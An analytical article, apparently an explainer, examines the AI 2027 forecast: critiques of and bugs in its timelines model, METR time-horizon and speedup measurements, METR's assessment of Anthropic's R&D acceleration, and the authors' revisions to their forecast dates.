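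titotal also fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity, and the other had reached a few months. METR's data covered only 11 models, so titotal thought they couldn't support a complicated formula, and saw no good reason to give this one a 40% or 45% chance.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It agreed that its original case for the formula was underdeveloped and that many different lines fit the data, and it withdrew a footnoted argument that titotal had shown to be faulty. But it now thought faster-than-exponential growth was more than 45% likely.

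The first argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon, because a horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The METR paper makes the same argument. titotal doubted that an infinite horizon means anything, since it implies a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. Lifland answered that the AI only has to do whatever people can do, however long it takes them.

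The second reason is that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, splitting work into parts and noticing mistakes, and an AI that gets better at these skills improves on all long tasks at once. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialized knowledge.

Neither argument shows when the faster growth begins, and the date depends on that. Lifland expected a substantial effect only at horizons of weeks to months. He estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings before checking what that meant for the formula. His estimates implied that between horizons of hours and weeks, each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last, and between weeks and years, 30% less. He concluded that the formula, which starts speeding up growth at 15 minutes, was too aggressive at short horizons. The best models of 2025 had horizons of hours, so their results couldn't test the part of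 the curve he was most confident about.

The team responded to the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable defense of the idea, but the published code let users change the two inputs separately without warning them that the result would then be meaningless.

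### The objection about past data

titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it matched what had already happened. The faster-than-exponential version fitted METR's earlier data poorly. The estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research were worse. For 2022 the model gave a multiplier of about 0.6, as though AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

The cause was a bug. Lifland estimated that AI was multiplying the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 in early 2025, and that a Superhuman Coder would multiply it by 8.5. He meant the gain above 1 to grow at a steady percentage rate between those points, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code did this to the whole multiplier instead. Halfway to the Superhuman Coder, the two versions give:

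- as written: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The bug therefore made AI's help arrive too early in the model, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. The corrected model fitted past data better in the faster-than-exponential case and worse in the exponential case. The team admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since it hadn't run this test before publishing.

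Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a revision in May 2025, mainly to account for diminishing returns to research effort. The team paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team called such shifts normal in a young field and still rejected the label "bad" in titotal's title, arguing that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. But the model was part of the published case that 2027 was plausible, and the corrections were found within a year.

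The team also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had.

### The picture and the model

Many more people saw the graph on the AI 2027 website than read the supplement. The graph showed past models as dots and a curve rising to a time horizon of years by March 2027. titotal noticed that the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%, and that the last dot was at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the simulation. He had meant to replace it with a real run before publication but ran out of time.

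The team later found another error. The code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself, so the drawn curve rose much faster in 2025 than intended. Both the drawn and intended curves were above the simulation's central run, the most typical of the runs in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027.

Shortly after AI 2027 came out, OpenAI released new models. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo posted the models' time horizons on the drawn curve and wrote that they fitted the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to call. titotal objected that the match was no evidence for the forecasting model, because the curve came from outside it. The team answered that the forecasting model's central run was lower in 2025, so the same results would have supported it more strongly. The team was right about the level, but conceded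 that the results were mostly evidence of a short doubling time, not of the faster-than-exponential growth that was in dispute.

The 0.66x grade compares real progress in the 80% horizon with the drawn curve, and the 1.04x grade compares it with the central run. The AI Futures Project added that a prediction made in April 2025 with its newer model would have scored between the two.

The drawn curve has a better claim than the central run to be the prediction. It was on the website in April 2025 as the progression of AI's abilities in the story, Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction, and anyone could have graded it without asking the team. The team chose the central run later, when answering titotal, by taking the most typical of the simulations that hit the story's date. That rule didn't use METR's new results, but nobody outside the team could have known in April 2025 which run would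 count. A grader judging what AI 2027 told its readers should therefore use the drawn curve's 0.66x. The central run's 1.04x is evidence about the simulation, and so about the method behind the story's date.

The 0.66x pace is still a bad guide to when a Superhuman Coder would arrive. The pace formula would move the arrival from March 2027 to March 2028 at 0.66x, and to February 2027 at 1.04x. But the drawn curve and the central run reach a similar level by the start of 2027, because the drawn curve gets ahead early and the central run catches up. Most of the apparent one-year delay comes from the shape of the drawn curve in 2025.

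The forecast for the end of 2026 has the same problem. The central run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then. In the newer model, a run the team set by hand to match the story's speed reaches about a year, roughly 17 times as long.

### A new version of the measure

The measure itself also changed after the forecast. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 at the end of January, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of at least eight hours instead of 14. The new tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered those of two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. This made the recent trend steeper:

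| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new results. The last column shows that the growth rate depends far more on the starting year than on the new tasks. The forum post *METR time horizons* put recent growth at about 10x a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

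The 55% rise in GPT-5's time horizon equals nearly three months of growth at the 131-day doubling time, although the model hadn't changed. The AI Futures Project therefore adjusted its comparison for the new version before grading. METR's estimates also have wide ranges. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. Both grades are rough because that range covers about nine months of progress at the same doubling time, as long as the whole period the team was grading.

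METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), even the larger set of tasks was soon nearly too easy for the best models.

### What a time horizon leaves out

FutureSearch's forecasters, who contributed to the same supplement, accepted most of METR's trend and still got a median of 2032 from the model and 2033 overall. They used the supplement's second method, which Lifland also preferred. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks, then estimates how long AI would take to cross each remaining gap to a Superhuman Coder. The estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

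| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| The AI company's own kind of work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to cross the time-horizon gap sooner than Lifland did, but it expected the other six gaps to take 62 months in total, against his 24.5. Schwarz explained FutureSearch's reasons in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Companies train AI on tasks with quick, automatic feedback, and he thought teaching an AI to do a six-month project without such feedback could hardly take less than six months. He also expected AI agents to have trouble dividing up work and communicating with one another.

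The AI Futures Project later acknowledged large weaknesses in using time horizons to forecast a date. METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were often new to the material, while a company's own engineers know its code. The project also expected horizons to become harder to measure as AI improved.

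Lifland tried to allow for these differences by raising the horizon a Superhuman Coder would need. He thought an AI that could do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough, but set the requirement on METR's tasks at 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Even if the horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would reach the bottom of that range in 2028 and the top at the end of 2033.

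## How does the predicted speedup of AI research compare with measurements?

A time horizon measures what an AI can do alone on test tasks, but AI 2027's plot depends on how much AI speeds up a company's research. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at 1.5 times its normal speed in early 2026, meaning that a week of research with AI produces as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier rises to 1.9 by the end of 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in mid-2027 and 2,000 in December.

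Published estimates of real speedups range from 0.84x (a slowdown) to 12x. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they measure.

### Four kinds of speedup

| Speedup | What goes faster |
|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Writing, testing and fixing code |
| Research-labor uplift | Everything the research staff do, including reading, planning and meetings |
| Software-research speedup | The discovery of better algorithms, which takes both labor and computing power for experiments |
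| Acceleration of all progress | The improvement of the company's models, which also depends on bigger training runs |

A gain in one row affects only part of what the next row measures, so the gain gets smaller down the table. Suppose research staff spend 60% of their time coding, and AI makes coding 10 times as fast. A job that took 100 hours now takes 46 hours, with 6 for coding and 40 for everything else. The labor uplift is 100 ÷ 46, or about 2.2x.

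The next step depends on how much research needs computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If the company has no extra chips for experiments, a labor uplift of 2.2x speeds up software research by a factor of 2.2^0.55, or about 1.5. If bigger training runs supply half of all progress and continue at their old rate, the company's models improve only about 1.3 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other coding uplifts.

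| Coding uplift | Labor uplift | Software-research speedup | Acceleration of all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.82x | 1.39x | 1.19x |
| 10x | 2.17x | 1.53x | 1.27x |
| Instant coding | 2.50x | 1.66x | 1.33x |

Even instant coding would speed up overall progress by only a third. The real effect could be larger, because staff would shift toward code-heavy work once code became quick to write, and managers might give them more chips.

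The calculation can also be run in reverse, from a speedup to the labor uplift it requires. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR asked what it would take for a company's models to improve twice as fast with no extra computing. She estimated that its algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labor and experiments have equal weight, the labor uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, which gave her a range of roughly 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs ever more labor to keep up the new pace. She guessed that after several months the necessary uplift might be about 10x.

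A 10x labor uplift means more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten researchers don't get ten times as much done in a day as one. Cotra compared it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Greenblatt calls this serial labor acceleration. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he described a 4x acceleration as one where the company would be equally happy to have its AI or staff who had no AI but somehow worked four hours in every hour.

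### Trials and surveys

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known controlled experiment. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a coding uplift of 0.84x. Afterward the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%, which would be an uplift of 1.25x.

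In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. The AI Futures Project's range of 1.04x to 1.2x comes from these results. METR thought they understated the speedup, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes take it away. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Both experiments studied open-source programmers, whose work differs from that of an AI company's staff.

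The higher figures come from Anthropic asking its own staff:

| Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Staff from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 1.25x |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Technical staff | Geometric mean 4x |
| October 2026 (internal models) | Staff reacting with emoji to polls on Slack | 12x |

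The table's rows don't form a single series, because they cover different groups and some report medians while others report means. A few very high answers can raise a mean but barely affect a median. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so the early figures may be too high for the company as a whole, in which case the true growth was even faster than the table suggests. The polls have no defined sample, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

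Self-reports also have a known bias, since developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, objecting to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

The AI Futures Project accepted that staff probably overestimate their uplift but thought the trend was still informative. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x in the September survey to 4x in the April survey, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold in seven months. If staff always overestimate the gain by the same proportion, the growth rate is still right. The team lengthened the implied doubling time from about two months to about three and a half, because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the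 current coding uplift at 2x, half the staff's April figure.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Output figures like this can overstate the speedup, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, and some of it contributes nothing to research. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview put the speedup of its research as a whole "well short of" 2x, in the same month that staff reported 4x. Both figures can be right, as the example above shows.

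### The 17% grade

The speedup of AI research got the lowest grade in February 2026, 0.17x, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting value and not of the growth. These invented numbers show how that produces such a low grade:

| | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 1.20x | 1.38x | 0.18 |
| Later estimate of reality | 1.05x | 1.23x | 0.18 |

Both lines rise equally fast, but the scenario's line reaches 1.23x after only a sixth of the nine months, so the pace formula gives 0.17x. Taken literally, that means each year of the scenario would take six years. The actual lag in the example is seven and a half months, and it stays constant as long as the lines remain parallel.

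Lifland probably made a slip when he wrote "17% slower" in the May 2026 exchange with Second Thoughts over what this grade meant. That would be a pace of 0.83x, which is above the 65% average for the whole scenario, so the team would have had no reason to explain it away.

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, corrected his article, but his underlying concern was reasonable. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that the lower starting point was one way the world was behind schedule, and its speedup figures were still its own estimates, which no outsider could check.

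### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI usage.

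METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x.

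METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that training computation hadn't sped up, and thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The AIs weren't yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

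METR's 1.9x estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap between 1.9x and 1.4x may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the data from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the rate otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. He added that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, while Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5x in its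 document on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published.

### How 1.9x became five months ahead

METR's figure and the one AI 2027 gives for the end of 2026 are both 1.9x, but they measure different things. METR's covers all progress, whatever the cause, while AI 2027's covers only the algorithmic progress that AI causes.

In the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues used METR's result to estimate that AI was speeding up all of Anthropic's progress by 1.7x. This fits METR's two main numbers, since 80% of the 0.9 gain is 0.72, which makes a speedup of about 1.7x. They concluded that the real speedup was five months ahead of the one predicted in AI 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

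In March or April 2027, five months after the assessment, OpenBrain's algorithmic research in the scenario is at least four times as fast as it would be without AI. A simple conversion gives a lead much shorter than five months. If algorithms and training computation contribute equally to progress, speeding up all progress 1.7x requires speeding up algorithms 2.4x, which the scenario reaches around the turn of the year.

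Diminishing returns explain much of the difference. AI 2027's multiplier compares a week with AI to a week without it from the same starting point, while METR compared this year's progress with earlier progress, when the remaining ideas were easier to find. In Greenblatt's model, a 7x labor uplift should speed up research by 7^0.55, or 2.9x, but Tadepalli found that it raised the overall pace by only about 1.6x. By that ratio, a 1.7x speedup of all progress corresponds to a little over 3x in AI 2027's terms. The scenario reaches that multiplier between January and March 2027, so the lead would be two to four months.

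Five months is therefore at the high end of what these conversions support. But if METR's estimate is right, the research speedup is no longer the part of the scenario furthest behind.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can check the 1.9x against the published index, but they can't check the 80%.

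Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence strengthens the case, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. Information can be commercially valuable without pointing to a large speedup. Cotra, who accepts the finding, hadn't seen the unredacted version either.

METR was fairly independent of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticized redactions.

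Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided the cause is plausibly AI. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such progress. Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic, which holds all the evidence, was less definite about the present than Cotra. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

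### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company also uses chips to test ideas before it trains a model. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind over this. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, because each researcher has more ideas to test. If Anthropic did so, the extra chips caused some of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing relative to its trend speeds up all progress by 1.24x with no change in AI's help. A week later he calculated that accounting for such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

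Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and he had no data showing that it did. Outside figures don't settle the question. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These figures give only an average growth rate, so they don't show whether spending grew faster than usual in the last year, and they include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power. A history of those allocations going back to 2024 would test the argument directly.

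METR's 80% might be fair if Anthropic moved chips into experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, since AI would then have caused the increase indirectly. The distinction between direct and indirect effects still matters for a forecast, because AI's help can grow as the models improve, but somebody has to buy the chips or take them from another use.

Tadepalli also doubted that the labor uplift could be as large as the staff polls suggest. He translated a 7x uplift into choices a manager might face:

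- **Computing power.** Losing 91% of its experimental computing would slow research by a factor of 0.09^0.45, or about a third of its old speed. A 7x uplift exactly offsets that, so Anthropic should prefer the loss to giving up its AI.
- **Staff.** Greenblatt's assumptions imply that a company needs about 49 times as many people to match a 7x increase in everyone's speed. Anthropic should therefore rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its AI.

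He suspected that few Anthropic researchers would agree with either statement. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x.

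The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the 1.3x leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave, and that model, from December 2025, was already capable at coding. The 1.3x is a fair measure of the past year's improvement, which is roughly what METR's acceleration requires, but it comes from a different company. Tadepalli expected the true uplift to be higher. His point about wording applies to all the surveys, because people who call themselves 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent gain of 1,100%.

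His argument also weakens a related inference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, read the doubled pace as evidence against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, on which extra research labor barely helps unless computing grows faster too. That inference holds only if the growth of computing for experiments stayed near its trend, and Davidson made an exception for the case in which it had sped up significantly.

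The comparison with AI 2027 depends heavily on the size and cause of the acceleration, which are both disputed. The table uses the simple conversion, which assumes that algorithms supply half of progress. Allowing for diminishing returns would move every date later in the story.

| Acceleration of all progress | Share due to AI | Speedup of all progress from AI | Equivalent algorithmic speedup | When the story reaches it |
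|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (top of METR's range) | 80% | 2.6x | 4.2x | Spring 2027 |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's index) | 80% | 1.7x | 2.4x | Turn of 2026 to 2027 |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x | 1.9x | End of 2026 |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 80% | 1.3x | 1.6x | Mid-2026 |
| 1.3x (bottom of METR's range) | 80% | 1.2x | 1.5x | Early 2026 |

With Tadepalli's share, the story is on schedule or slightly behind reality. Only a low estimate of the acceleration itself puts reality clearly behind.

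### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own research had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

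Tadepalli considered these results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. He had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of DeepMind, but new Gemini 4 models closed most of the gap in public models within months. He argued that if a company can catch up without much help from AI, that help doesn't yet decide who leads.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, complicated this in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report and the interview may cover different periods, since DeepMind released two stronger models after Argon. They may also use different standards, because an AI can contribute to every part of a project without measurably speeding it up. The report is based on measurements and Kavukcuoglu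 gave no number, so the report is better evidence about the period it covers. It can't show whether the rate changed in November. If the rate did change, DeepMind's recovery no longer counts against METR's explanation.

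## How and why did the authors change their dates?

The AI 2027 forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. The table lists each published median and the milestone it refers to. Brendan Halstead, who writes the forecast updates with Kokotajlo and Lifland, published his first full set of estimates in August 2026. "AGI" in the first row means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
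|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman Coder: 2030; AGI: 2031 | | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: 2032 | | A new model, with less help from AI in the early years |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 | | Faster growth in coding time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027; Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 | Automated Coder: January 2030 | Automated Coder: January 2029 | Two new ways of estimating the date |
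| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably 2027 | The same | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The rows give dates for different events. In August, Kokotajlo expected the Superhuman AI Researcher 13 months after the Automated Coder. Lifland's January 2030 is at least two years later than the 2027 in the November forecast, but the real shift is larger, because the earlier date was for automating all of a company's research, which is harder than automating its coding. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's change from 2028 to late 2029 understates how much later his forecast became during 2025.

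Tracking one author's coding forecasts gives the fairest comparison. Lifland's date moved from 2030 to 2032, back to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. By August 2026 it was almost the same as it had been 16 months earlier, though it was now for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the Superhuman Coder.

The assumptions behind the dates changed too. In August 2026, the team made its forecasts conditional on the fastest technically feasible development. Until then, the authors hadn't agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary materials implied they did, while some authors were assuming they didn't. An author who had been allowing for slowdowns would get an earlier date just by dropping that allowance.

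### December 2025: a new model

The AI Futures Model, published on 31 December 2025, replaced the simulation in which critics had found errors. It tracks effective compute, which is the computation in the leading company's training runs multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the company's coding and gets better at choosing experiments. This speeds up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a threshold that the forecaster has to estimate separately. In December the team estimated it using METR's coding time horizons.

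*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. The team attributed much of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. For example, if the remaining progress would take six years without AI, an average speedup of 1.5x would cut this to four years, but 1.1x would cut it only to about five and a half.

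Lifland's own date moved less than the model's. He had already put the Superhuman Coder at 2030, although by his account the old model's output was December 2028. He then moved his median to mid-2032, although the April 2026 update gives his earlier figure as "early 2032". In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had added extra time to the model's date. He again added time, but less, because the new model was better tested.

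### January 2026: the reported delay

News outlets presented the new model as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the *Guardian* ran an article under nearly the same headline. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

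On 27 January the AI Futures Project replied that several such articles contained "substantial errors". The articles had compared the old mode with a new median and treated one author's forecast as another's. The model's website lets visitors enter their own estimates, but it originally opened with Lifland's, and four newspapers reported the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's mid-2032 is about five years later than the 2027 in the scenario's title, but the two dates are different people's forecasts, and one is a median while the other is a mode.

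The team accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modes prominently, and it changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's estimates. Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated the confusion between mode and median. On 22 November 2025, six weeks before the articles, they added a note to the top of AI 2027 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

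The forecast did move later, as the newspapers reported. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2028, but by January he didn't expect even the Automated Coder until late 2029. When a commenter wondered whether the authors had chosen 2027 to scare people, one of them replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

### April 2026: faster time horizons

On 2 April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, and the latest models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three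 years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first of Kokotajlo's two adjustments has the larger effect. Ten doublings take 55 months at his old rate and 40 at his new one, or 15 months less. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. These figures assume that every doubling takes equally long. Kokotajlo expects later ones to be quicker, so the actual reductions would be smaller. His date moved by about a year and a half.

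The change to the doubling time is based on METR's data, which anyone can check, while the one-year requirement is the authors' judgment of how capable an AI must be to replace every software engineer in a company. They cut that requirement by two thirds because of one impressive model.

The team also cited two pieces of evidence besides the tests. Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also still expected automated AI research sooner than the team did. The team gave these researchers' opinions only a little weight, arguing that if no researchers had held them, that would have been a good reason to doubt an early date.

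### August 2026: three ways to set the threshold

By August the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The team therefore added two other ways to estimate the threshold in its model, coding uplift and company revenue. It calls the three methods anchors, and all three authors gave the most weight to coding uplift.

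**Coding uplift.** The simple version of this method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making coding 2x as fast, that the gain was doubling every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

doublings needed = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

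Adding this to mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the date shown in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The next table shows the effect of changing one of his three estimates at a time.

| Change | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys imply | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4x, as staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
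| Current uplift is 1.2x, the top of METR's experimental range | 33 | May 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

The least certain input is the current uplift, which moves the date by 20 months between the third and fourth rows. The required uplift matters less, because raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's main advantage over time horizons, for which Lifland once considered requirements from one month to 1,200 years plausible.

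The full model predicts faster growth than this simple calculation, because the doubling time shrinks as AI comes close to doing all the work. If AI does 95% of a coding job instantly, the job takes a twentieth of the usual time, an uplift of 20x. Raising the share to 97.5% doubles the uplift to 40x, so a steadily rising share makes the uplift grow faster and faster. The model also allows AI's share to reach 100%, because the authors consider it unrealistic that people would always remain better than AI at some important coding tasks.

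One commenter objected that uplift measures how well people work with AI, while the Automated Coder has to work without people. A 20x uplift could depend entirely on the 5% of the job that people still do, and the AI would then accomplish nothing alone. The method therefore relies heavily on the assumption that AI will finish the last few percent soon after the rest.

The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the team expected the index to rise about 15 points a year. One author extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

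For example, to reach a hypothetical threshold of $1 trillion in annualized revenue, Anthropic would need to grow about 15-fold from the roughly $65 billion it had at the end of July. At sixfold growth a year, the middle of the range the team assumed, it would get there in early 2028. At the 2.4-fold yearly rate it recorded over the next three months, it would get there in autumn 2029. Revenue also depends on things besides the AI's capability, such as prices and how many chips the company uses to serve customers.

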